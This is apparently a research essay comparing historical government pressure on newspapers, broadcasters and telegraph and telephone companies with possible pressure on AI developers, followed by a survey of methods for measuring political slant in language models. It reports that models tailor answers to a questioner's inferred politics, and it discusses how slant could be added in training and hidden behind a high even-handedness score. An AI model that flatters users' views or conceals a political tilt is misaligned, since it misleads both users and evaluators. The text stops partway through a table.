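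Two other studies suggest that money from readers and advertisers helped newspapers become independent of political parties. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, found that 11% of urban dailies called themselves independent in 1870 and 62% did in 1920. They credit cheaper newsprint and better presses, which let papers sell to far more people and made a mass audience worth more than a party's support. They also compared coverage of the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s with coverage of Teapot Dome, an oil-lease scandal of the 1920s, and found much less bias and heated language in the later case. But so much else changed in America over those fifty years that we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the shift was due to revenue.

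Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, gets closer to cause and effect by comparing different places in the 1880s. Towns with higher advertising rates had more independent newspapers. Because independent newspapers might themselves attract advertisers, Petrova used local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which changed the value of newspaper space for reasons unrelated to the newspapers' politics, and found the same result. But the study concerns formal ties to parties and, as Szeidl and Szucs point out, doesn't test capture by a government. A newspaper can be independent of every party and still give favourable coverage to whoever buys its advertising.

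Private revenue doesn't seem to fully explain what protected the press. Outside the Reconstruction South, governors apparently had no more influence over papers with little private revenue than over other papers. Competition may also have helped, since cities often had several dailies and a governor who favoured one would still have faced the others.

The American result is the best evidence that dependence on government need not distort the press, and it should lower estimates of how much influence a few AI contracts could have. But it does not contradict the Argentine result. A Republican paper that already supported a Republican governor had little more support to offer, whereas an AI developer that promises to be even-handed could shift further towards the government. The Argentine effect, a quarter of a front page a month, was a small change within a newspaper and might not have affected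 which papers survived or how many copies they sold. The American study covers state governments, which had much less to offer a business than today's federal government does.

### Licences and merger approvals

Broadcasters depend on government even when they take no money from it, because they need licences. On a White House tape from September 15, 1972, President Richard Nixon predicted "damnable, damnable problems" for the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in. He noted that the company would have to renew its television licence. Within months, rival groups, some including Nixon supporters, challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The Post kept both licences and continued its Watergate reporting.

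CBS conceded more. In October 1972 it broadcast the first of two long reports on Watergate, which took up about 14 minutes of a half-hour bulletin. Charles Colson, a Nixon aide, telephoned the chairman of CBS, William Paley, to complain. Paley objected to the report within the company, and the second part ran for about eight minutes. The call may not have caused the cut, since an editor could have had ordinary reasons to trim such a long item. That December another White House official, Clay Whitehead, proposed longer licences for local stations while urging them to take responsibility for bias in the network news they carried. The networks themselves needed no licence, so the administration was pressing them through the stations that did.

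These episodes show what officials wanted. Without a comparison like the Hungarian one, they can't show how much the news changed overall.

The 2025 approval of Paramount's merger with Skydance is better documented. Paramount owned CBS, so the $8 billion deal required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, to approve the transfer of its stations. In October 2024 Trump sued over how CBS's *60 Minutes* edited an interview with Kamala Harris, then his election opponent. That December a law firm called the Center for American Rights asked the FCC to attach conditions about ideological bias at CBS. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the companies replied in January that viewpoint conditions would override CBS's editorial discretion and amount to an attack on the First Amendment.

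In early July Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million. On July 24 the FCC approved Paramount's merger with Skydance by two votes to one, with the only Democrat dissenting (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Approves Skydance–Paramount Merger Amid ‘Back-Door’ Deal Allegations*, 2025). By then Skydance had promised in writing that programming would reflect views from across the political spectrum. It had also promised an ombudsman who would review complaints of bias for at least two years. According to the FCC's announcement (2025), the ombudsman would report to the company's president. The Center for American Rights had suggested an ombudsman in January.

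These events are on record, but the reasons for them are disputed. The dissenter, Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, accuses the FCC of having "used its vast power to pressure Paramount" into settling. In its order, the FCC calls the lawsuit unrelated to its review. Companies do settle weak lawsuits to save trouble, and a new owner may want to change a newsroom for its own reasons. But the settlement cost 0.2% of the merger's value, so paying it would have made sense to remove even a small risk to the deal. The companies' change of position is harder to explain away. In January they opposed conditions on viewpoint as unconstitutional, and by July Skydance was offering commitments on the same subject.

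The commitments sound fair, and an opposition party could support all of them, but the complaints that led to them came from one side. The Center had sent the FCC a report that television coverage of the new Trump administration was 92% negative, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the commitments as a way to "root out the bias" in national news. A developer that promises a regulator neutrality could face the same problem, because even if the promise is reasonable, an interested party would decide when the developer had broken it.

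None of these documents measures whether CBS's coverage changed. Researchers could test this by comparing its reporting on the administration with that of other networks, before and after the approval. ABC would be a poor comparison, because it had paid $15 million to settle a different Trump lawsuit in December 2024, and that pressure may also have affected its coverage. Researchers who study chatbots will have the same trouble finding a comparison if a government presses several developers at once.

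Paramount soon needed regulators' approval again, this time for its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. In September 2026 it settled a legal challenge by 12 state attorneys general, agreeing to create a five-person board to protect CNN and CBS News from influence by owners and shareholders. Katz (2026), in *Can Paramount’s CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?*, points out that Paramount's own directors will choose all five members. Funds tied to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi are due to contribute $24 billion and will hold 38.5% of the company's non-voting shares. Gomez criticised the FCC for approving that foreign ownership, according to Talkers' *FCC’s Gomez Criticizes Paramount Settlement* (2026).

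A government that wanted to influence CNN would probably approach its owner, so a board that could resist the owner would also help CNN resist the government. But a board appointed by the owner's directors seems unlikely to resist the owner when it matters most. A company that grows by acquisition also repeatedly needs government approval, so it may want to stay on good terms with officials between deals.

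### When dependence changed coverage

Governments could influence the media more easily when there were few outlets. Montesinos could deal with a handful of channel owners, and Origo was one of only two leading news sites in Hungary, while American governors faced many competing outlets. AI is similarly concentrated, with only a few leading developers.

Officials also needed discretion over the money. Télam could place advertisements in any outlet, and Hungary's state-owned companies moved their spending within weeks of a sale or a quarrel. The published rules for buying AI limit this discretion somewhat, but officials still have a good deal of it over Pentagon agreements, data-centre permits and chip exports.

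There is mixed evidence that weak private revenue makes news outlets more dependent on government favour. The Republican papers of the Reconstruction South fit this explanation. In Argentina, however, government advertising was clearly linked to coverage at *Clarín*, the best-selling daily, although it made up less than 5% of the paper's advertising in 2004. *Clarín*'s parent company had received larger favours. After it defaulted on its debts, Congress passed a law that stopped foreign creditors from taking it over, and the government extended its cable television licences. Similarly, private customers protect large AI developers against the loss of a government contract, but much less against wider threats to their business.

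Secrecy mattered a great deal in Peru, where a single video helped bring down the government. In Hungary, anyone could see the state's advertisements in friendly papers, yet the favours continued for years. The public can see only parts of many AI contracts, and a gradual change in a chatbot's answers would be harder to notice than an advertisement.

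## What happened when telegraph and telephone companies depended on government?

Telegraph and telephone companies are "carriers", businesses that carry other people's messages. Like AI developers, they sold one general service to both the public and the government, and their users saw very little of how it worked. Newspaper readers who suspect favouritism can compare their paper with another, but someone who handed a telegram to a clerk in 1876 couldn't tell who else read it or whether other customers got a better deal.

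The companies also needed the government's goodwill. In November 1866 the State Department ran up about $25,000 in telegraph charges, as much as the president earned in a year, mostly for one coded message to Paris. Secretary of State William Seward refused to pay. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, the cable company badly wanted the money, but it also wanted federal business and might need support for future cables. Its directors sent Seward polite and often apologetic letters for more than a year, and the dispute was still in court in 1871.

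### Western Union and the election of 1876

By 1866 Western Union controlled more than 90% of the American telegraph business. Its main partner was the Associated Press (AP), a coalition of newspaper associations that distributed news by wire. Blondheim notes in *Rehearsal for media regulation* that few Americans had heard of AP, although practically everyone who could read saw its reports every day. People who use a chatbot inside another company's product may know just as little about who built the model.

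Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) protected each other. AP got exclusive access to Western Union's wires and promised never to support a competing telegraph company (Lasar, 2011). A newspaper that criticised AP risked losing its AP membership.

In November 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden won about 250,000 more votes than the Republican Rutherford Hayes, but fell one electoral vote short of a majority. For months the parties disputed the results in three southern states and one electoral vote in Oregon. Congress set up a commission, which sided with Hayes by eight votes to seven, giving him the presidency by 185 electoral votes to 184.

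In *America's First Lesson in the Power and Peril of Concentrated Control* (2013), an extract from the book *The Master Switch*, Wu argues that Hayes might never have become president without Western Union's help. Wu accuses AP of slanting the news and Western Union of showing the Hayes campaign its rivals' private telegrams.

The accusation of slant has decent support. Hayes was a close friend of William Henry Smith, AP's main political operator. Wu says AP repeatedly ran stories about Hayes's honesty, left out scandals and turned down favourable stories about other candidates. *News Over the Wires*, Blevins's summary of Blondheim's book of the same name, also describes coverage that favoured Hayes while appearing objective. Tilden's supporters called the agency the "Hayessociated Press". Di Tella and Franceschelli measured slant on Argentine front pages, but none of these accounts measures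 AP's, and AP had no national rival to compare it with. It is also unclear whether the coverage moved many votes, since Tilden won the popular vote, but the election was so close that a small effect could have mattered.

The accusation about telegrams is more serious, and accounts of it differ. Lasar, drawing on the historian Paul Starr, writes that during the months of dispute Western Union secretly passed leading Democrats' telegrams to Smith, who sent the intelligence on to the Hayes camp with instructions. Wu writes that the company offered its help late on election day. In History News Network's account, Western Union leaked one telegram to the pro-Hayes New York Times to keep Hayes from conceding.

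The events of election night can be explained without a leak. Lasar reports that nervous Democrats themselves asked the Times for news of the results, from which its managing editor concluded that the race was still open. Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election* stresses the telegrams that the former general Daniel Sickles sent to four states urging vigilance, and AP dispatches reporting that Hayes had won Florida and Oregon. A leak during the following months is more plausible, and would have been more useful to Hayes.

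In public, however, Western Union's president, William Orton, resisted demands from both parties (Jepsen, 2014, *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius*). In December 1876, a Democratic-led House committee wanted telegrams between Louisiana's Republican governor and the national party, and a Republican-led Senate committee wanted telegrams about an alleged Democratic bribe in Oregon. Orton refused both and argued that the parties had the same interest in keeping telegrams private. The next month, after the House threatened to imprison the company's executive committee, Western Union gave in and released about 3,000 telegrams.

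A neutral carrier would refuse both sides, but Orton, a keen Republican, could have refused in public and still helped Hayes in private. His company had gathered more than 30,000 election telegrams in New York to keep them from Congress, and Democrats accused him of letting party associates remove some before the committees saw them. Few coded Republican telegrams surfaced, which is consistent with that accusation but could also mean that Republicans used codes less.

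The best-documented leak came too late to affect the election. In 1878 the New York Tribune, a Republican paper, published coded telegrams in which Democrats discussed buying electoral votes. The American Conservative reports that an anonymous sender had given the Tribune's editor more than 700 of them. According to Jepsen, many people assumed that they came from the batches Western Union had handed to Congress, in which case the leaker may have been a politician or an official. Lasar, quoting Starr, says that most of the telegrams the Senate obtained did not survive, but some that discredited Tilden did. Without the missing telegrams, historians may never establish where the Tribune's came from.

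AP probably did slant its news towards Hayes, and Western Union may well have passed on telegrams, but Wu's suggestion that this decided the election goes beyond the evidence. Republicans controlled the boards that reviewed the votes in the disputed southern states, and they had a majority of one on the commission. They also won over southern Democrats by promising to withdraw federal troops. These advantages could have been enough on their own. American Heritage adds that House Democrats investigated in 1878 and found no substantial evidence linking Hayes himself to any irregularities.

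It is also unclear how far dependence on government explains the companies' behaviour. Western Union had good reason to want a friendly president. Republican governments had given railroad and telegraph companies large grants of land, and the Union Army had built many of the lines that Western Union later owned. Congress could also do the company great harm. In 1866 it had passed a law to encourage competitors, and Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* describes that law as the first round of a three-decade battle with Western Union. Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* counts 96 bills and resolutions about the two companies' monopoly between 1870 and 1910.

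But loyalty to the Republicans hadn't protected Western Union. In the company's *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, dated December 1873, Orton attacked a Republican cabinet member's plan for a government telegraph. None of these accounts describes an official threatening Western Union or AP to get better coverage. The companies seem to have tried to put a party in power because they liked it and expected to benefit. An AI developer could do the same without any official complaining to it, and rules about contracts wouldn't prevent this.

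### AT&T's secret room

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the US National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some communications without warrants. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. In January 2006, AT&T customers sued the company in California for helping the NSA. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, supported them with a sworn statement, the *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

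Klein's evidence concerned an AT&T building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented the customers, summarises it in *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*. Internet traffic reached the building as light in fibre-optic cables, and a splitter divided the light into two identical signals. One continued to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A, which EFF says the NSA controlled. The splitter copied everything on those cables, including messages to AT&T customers from people who were not customers themselves.

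J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser at the FCC, examined Klein's account as an expert witness for the customers. According to EFF's summary, the equipment in the room was well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data for surveillance. Klein could describe the wiring, but not what the agency kept or read. His evidence also doesn't explain why AT&T agreed. The company may have wanted to protect its government business, or its managers may have thought they were helping to prevent another attack.

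AT&T did not change the messages that passed through its splitter, so the case is not evidence that a government can get a company to slant content. It does show that a large company can cooperate secretly for years when the work needs only a few trusted people. No customer could have discovered the splitter by sending test emails, and an AI developer could hand over users' conversations just as secretly. A slanted answer is harder to hide, because it has to reach the user, and a tester can ask the same question.

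In July 2008 Congress ended the lawsuits by passing the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had met one of several conditions. One condition was that the company had received a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge dismissed the case against AT&T in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

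Supporters argued that companies shouldn't face ruinous damages for helping in an emergency when they relied on the government's word, and that others would refuse next time if they did. That argument is reasonable for the weeks after the attacks but weaker for cooperation that went on for years, because AT&T had plenty of lawyers and existing law already protected companies that acted on a court order or a proper certification. The immunity also set an example for companies deciding whether to cooperate with later requests. In Besley and Prat's terms, it lowered the transaction cost of a favour, since a company that expects Congress to rescue it has less to fear from exposure.

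### Did Qwest lose contracts for refusing?

In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had asked several telephone companies for customers' calling records after the 2001 attacks, and that Qwest, a company based in Denver, had refused. Unnamed sources told the paper that the NSA had hinted that refusal could hurt Qwest's chances of getting classified work. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, confirmed the refusal and said the agency had offered no warrant.

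In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling about $52 million of Qwest shares in 2001 while he knew the company was likely to miss its targets. He argued in his defence that he had expected secret government contracts to bring in more revenue. In court papers that became public that October, he claimed that the NSA had made a request at a meeting on February 27, 2001, that he had refused it because he thought it improper, and that the agency had then denied Qwest the work.

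Nacchio's account calls for caution because he was trying to avoid prison, and it helped explain why the contracts he said he expected had never arrived. The jury didn't hear it, so prosecutors never cross-examined anyone about it at trial. Redactions hid much of the detail. An agency can also pass over a supplier for ordinary reasons, such as price or the quality of a rival's bid. The meeting took place more than six months before the attacks, so whatever the NSA asked for there can't have been a response to them.

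The refusal is fairly well supported, since USA Today reported it independently of the trial. The claim that the government punished the company for it rests mainly on Nacchio's word. The Anthropic dispute is much better evidence that the government can penalize a company for refusing, because officials announced those penalties publicly.

The lack of proof is weak evidence against Nacchio's account, though, because outsiders would probably have seen much the same thing if it were true. An agency can punish a supplier quietly by giving the next secret contract to another company, and the public may not know that the contract exists.

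### Common carriage

Lawmakers' main answer to favouritism by carriers was common carriage, the duty to serve every customer on equal terms. Long before the telegraph, English courts held that ferrymen, innkeepers and others who offered their services to the public had to accept anyone who could pay, at a reasonable price. Lasar notes that Congress did not clearly define telegraph and telephone companies as common carriers until 1910.

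The Communications Act of 1934 required carriers to provide service on reasonable request, publish their prices and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers. Suppose a telegraph company charged one news agency a cent a word and a new competitor three cents for the same service. The competitor could compare its bill with the published price and complain to the FCC, which could order the company to charge both the same. The FCC didn't have to read the news reports or decide whether they were fair.

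Common carriage would have dealt with part of the problem in the 1870s. When the reformer Henry George tried to start a rival news service in 1879, Western Union cut it off from the wires, which common carriage forbids, and the business collapsed. With equal access, a news agency friendlier to Tilden could have competed with AP, though it would still have needed newspapers willing to buy its reports.

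Common carriage would not have stopped AP from praising Hayes, because AP wrote its own reports. It would not have protected privacy either, because a carrier can charge everyone the same price and still show their messages to a politician. AT&T's splitter, for example, treated all the traffic on a cable alike. Privacy needs a separate rule. Congress banned surveillance of personal letters in the Post Office Act of 1792, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024). For telegrams, Jepsen describes a patchwork of state laws.

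Some of these rules would also suit AI developers. A rule could require them to offer both parties' campaigns the same model at the same price, with the same restrictions. An investigator could check compliance by reading contracts and invoices. A privacy rule could limit when a developer may show a user's conversations to officials.

Anyone can check a telegraph company's work by comparing the message handed in with the message delivered, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so there is no original to compare them with. A developer could also fully meet the duty of equal service while slanting its model. If the chatbot told every user that the president's tariffs were a success, Democrats and Republicans would be getting the same service at the same price.

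In 2021 Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that common carriage, which applies to telephone lines, might also suit large social media platforms. These platforms resemble telephone companies more than chatbots do, because they mostly distribute what their users write. Even so, the Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. An AI developer would probably argue that composing an answer involves more editorial judgement than arranging other people's posts.

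If a legislature tried to solve this by requiring balanced answers, it would bring back the main problem with the federal buying rules. A regulator whom the president may have appointed would have to judge whether a reply about tariffs was fair to the president.

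## How is political slant in a model measured?

Researchers have measured political slant by giving models political quizzes, asking people to rate the models' answers, and comparing what the models write for opposing sides. The results often conflict, sometimes for the same model, because each method counts something different as slant.

### Political quizzes

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz written for people, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In several early studies, most of the chatbots given the quiz scored on the libertarian left.

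In 2024 Röttger and colleagues showed that rewording the questions in such quizzes can change a model's answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the quiz in 300 set-ups, varying the language, instructions, order of the options and other details. Most of the models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all shifted their positions, so a single run of the quiz is weak evidence.

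Debevc and colleagues also worked out the quiz's unpublished formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. A typical economic proposition can move the result more than twice as far as a social one, and a proposition about monopolies has no effect at all. In their design, a model that answers at random scores in the centre on average, so it looks the same as a model with considered moderate views. They suspect this is why some of the smallest models scored near the centre.

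A quiz also forces the model to take a side. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model completed 84 unfinished sentences freely and presented several points of view every time. On this account, the left lean in earlier studies may come from the quiz format rather than an underlying political orientation.

Forced choice can't fully explain this slant, though. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, asked 27 models to write a short essay on each Political Compass proposition, then had another model rate how far each essay agreed with it. Most models were still left-wing and socially liberal. They also asked each model to write from extreme positions, to see how much of the compass it would argue for. GPT-5-mini was well to the left by default, at −6.2 on the economic scale, but its essays covered 62% of the compass. DeepSeek-R1 was much nearer the centre but covered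 only about 1%. A conservative who wants help with a speech might therefore do better with GPT-5-mini, but you couldn't tell that from a quiz score alone.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans.

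| How the question began | Share of answers closer to Democrats' views |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel gave models questions without saying who was asking. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked who the person was, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adapt to an imagined left-leaning researcher, though they accept that the lean under the standard prompt is real. Models shift further right than left partly because a model that starts at 75% has more room to move right. Still, the same model could look progressive to an auditor and conservative to a Republican official, and a test that uses only one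 kind of questioner would miss that.

### Parliaments and candidates

The centre of the Political Compass doesn't correspond to the centre of any real country's politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compares models with actual parties instead. The researchers had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, then compared the votes with each party's record. They left out the motions' preambles, which often contain persuasive language. In all three countries, the models were centre-left economically and far from the right-conservative parties. On social questions in the Netherlands, however, they were closer to the Christian Democrats than to the Greens.

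Nobody hand-picked these motions to test chatbots, which is an advantage over a quiz. But the Dutch and Norwegian tests still allowed only "for" or "against", so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would side with the parties that support the most motions. Most of the models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

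A Swedish team gave six newer models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, without forcing them to choose (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). The researchers classified the 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, then compared them with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT produced mostly neutral texts. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

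In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

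OpenAI objected, fairly, that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. People also rarely ask for such advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that only 0.01% of US Claude conversations include requests about whom or what to vote for. But the two models got the same instructions and gave nearly opposite answers, so the forced choice alone can't explain which way each one leaned. Their sources may have contributed, since Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

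### What readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured slant by asking 10,007 Americans to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed respondents pairs of the answers, collecting 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

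Because Democrats agreed, this evidence is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. In the study, a simple instruction to be neutral also made the answers seem less slanted, so part of the problem was easy to fix. But people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted, as some would if a model told them who won the 2020 election. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

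### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in nine kinds of task that include essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the tested model had helped both sides equally well, whether it had acknowledged opposing views, and whether it had refused. The main score is the share of pairs in which the help was judged equal.

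| Model | Even-handedness | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No system prompt |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own system prompt |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No system prompt |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own system prompt |

The Claude models' system prompt told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no such instruction, which may explain some of the gap between them. The models also used different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic says it made the conditions as comparable as it could, but acknowledges that the differences might affect the results. Gemini ranked first without a system prompt, so a model didn't need one to score well.

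The other two measures complicate the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%, although Grok scored slightly higher for even-handedness. Acknowledging the other side isn't always helpful, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats. It matters more whether caveats appear equally often for both sides.

Anthropic also checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. High agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-5 and Claude differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed polite answers that didn't do what the user asked, while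 Claude failed them. Claude's stricter grading seems right, because an essay that only says the issue is complicated gives the user no real help.

Anthropic has continued to use the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

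In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site did not find how many prompt pairs were used, what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own test of Sonnet and Haiku with a grader from another company, which passed them on 34 to 36 of 36 mirrored prompt pairs. Because a single failure in 36 pairs lowers the score by almost three percentage points, this result is only loosely consistent with Anthropic's.

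A score of 99% leaves little room to show improvement, since the remaining 1% is 13 or 14 pairs on the full set. The test also covers mainly US politics and weights every topic equally. It measures only one answer at a time, so a model could pass every pair and still drift towards one side over a long conversation.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's test, published a month before Anthropic's, scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, the angry liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and the angry conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1 for the five forms of bias OpenAI defines, with lower scores meaning less bias.

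The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose scores were already low. The worst scores OpenAI reports for its older models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions, did worse on angry ones, and were least objective on angry liberal ones.

That last result suggests that the models lean left but doesn't establish it. A model could respond badly to an angry liberal by echoing the anger or by dismissing it, and either would raise the score. OpenAI found that its models rarely dismissed the user, so echoing, which would be a lean to the left, is the more likely explanation.

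OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be tiny even if political answers were often slanted. Anthropic's midterms post reports that about 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than roughly 0.2% of political answers showed bias. That is still very low, but it depends on OpenAI's own grader detecting the bias.

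The test excludes web search, so it would miss slant that comes from the sources a model retrieves, as some of Grok's slant may have. OpenAI has since added an integration to ChatGPT that brings in registration deadlines and polling places, as described in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), but this concerns accuracy more than slant.

### Consistency of tone

A model can help both political sides and still treat one more favourably. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) gives models the same instruction for both subjects in each of 50 opposing pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that distinguished extremists from ordinary believers. This clear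 difference counts as a political slant only if one accepts the paper's coding of Islam as a left-wing subject and Christianity as a right-wing one.

One way to measure political slant uses two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair of responses, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques. Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully the model does what the user asked. The scores are meant to catch opposite problems. A model that hedges everything would score well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while a model that enthusiastically supports whichever side the user names would do the reverse.

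| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's paired requests. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness on those pairs and 38% for consistent tone on their own test. Both scores can be right, because a model can write a full-length essay for each side and still treat one side's claims with more suspicion. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on Anthropic's pairs, below the 96% that Anthropic had reported for Grok 4. The models, graders and set-ups differed, so the gap doesn't show how much Grok changed.

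The helpfulness score doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally, because the judge rates each answer separately and the score is the average of those ratings. Suppose a full answer counts as 100% and a partial one as 50%. A model that always helped the left fully and the right partially would score 75%, the same as a model that gave each side an equal mix of full and partial answers.

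Phan and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3-14B to treat opposing subjects alike. Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised its sentiment score from 21% to 62%, its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%, and its score on Anthropic's pairs from 82% to 98%. An instruction alone was less effective. Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness made the tone of Claude models more consistent but made the models less helpful by about the same amount.

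These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to reduce slant, but less so if a government is pressing the developer to add it. Phan and colleagues cite work by the researcher David Rozado showing that light training can move a model to almost any position on the political spectrum.

### Scores that leave out direction

Neither Anthropic's score nor OpenAI's shows which side a slanted answer favoured. Suppose a model gives the left the better answer in 5% of pairs before a government contract and gives the right the better answer in 5% afterwards, treating both sides equally in the rest. It scores 95% for even-handedness both times, even though its slant has reversed.

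A signed tilt would reveal the switch. Let $L$ be the share of pairs in which the left got the better answer and $R$ the share in which the right did. Then

$$\text{even-handedness} = 1 - (L + R), \qquad \text{signed tilt} = R - L.$$

| | Left favoured | Right favoured | Even-handedness | Signed tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | 5% | 0% | 95% | −5 points |
| After the contract | 0% | 5% | 95% | +5 points |
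| Errors on both sides | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 0 |

The score could even improve while the model switched from favouring the left to favouring the right. If it favoured the right in only 2% of pairs after the contract, even-handedness would rise from 95% to 98%, and the developer could truthfully report its best result ever, even though the tilt had moved from −5 to +2.

However, a high score limits the possible tilt, because a model can't favour one side in more pairs than it fails. If the grader catches every slanted pair, a model scoring 99% can tilt at most one point either way, while Grok 4.3, at 53%, could tilt by up to 47 points. Not knowing the direction of the tilt therefore matters most for models with low scores, and for slants too subtle for the grader to detect.

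A signed tilt can hide slant because opposite slants cancel out. A model that favoured the left on climate and the right on crime could have a tilt of zero despite being slanted on both topics. Testers should publish both numbers, with a breakdown by topic. This wouldn't take much extra work. Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions are public, so an outsider could rerun the test and have the grader record which answer in each failed pair was better.

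| Test | Does it report direction? |
|---|---|
| Political Compass and similar quizzes | Yes |
| Parliamentary votes (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, compared with real parties |
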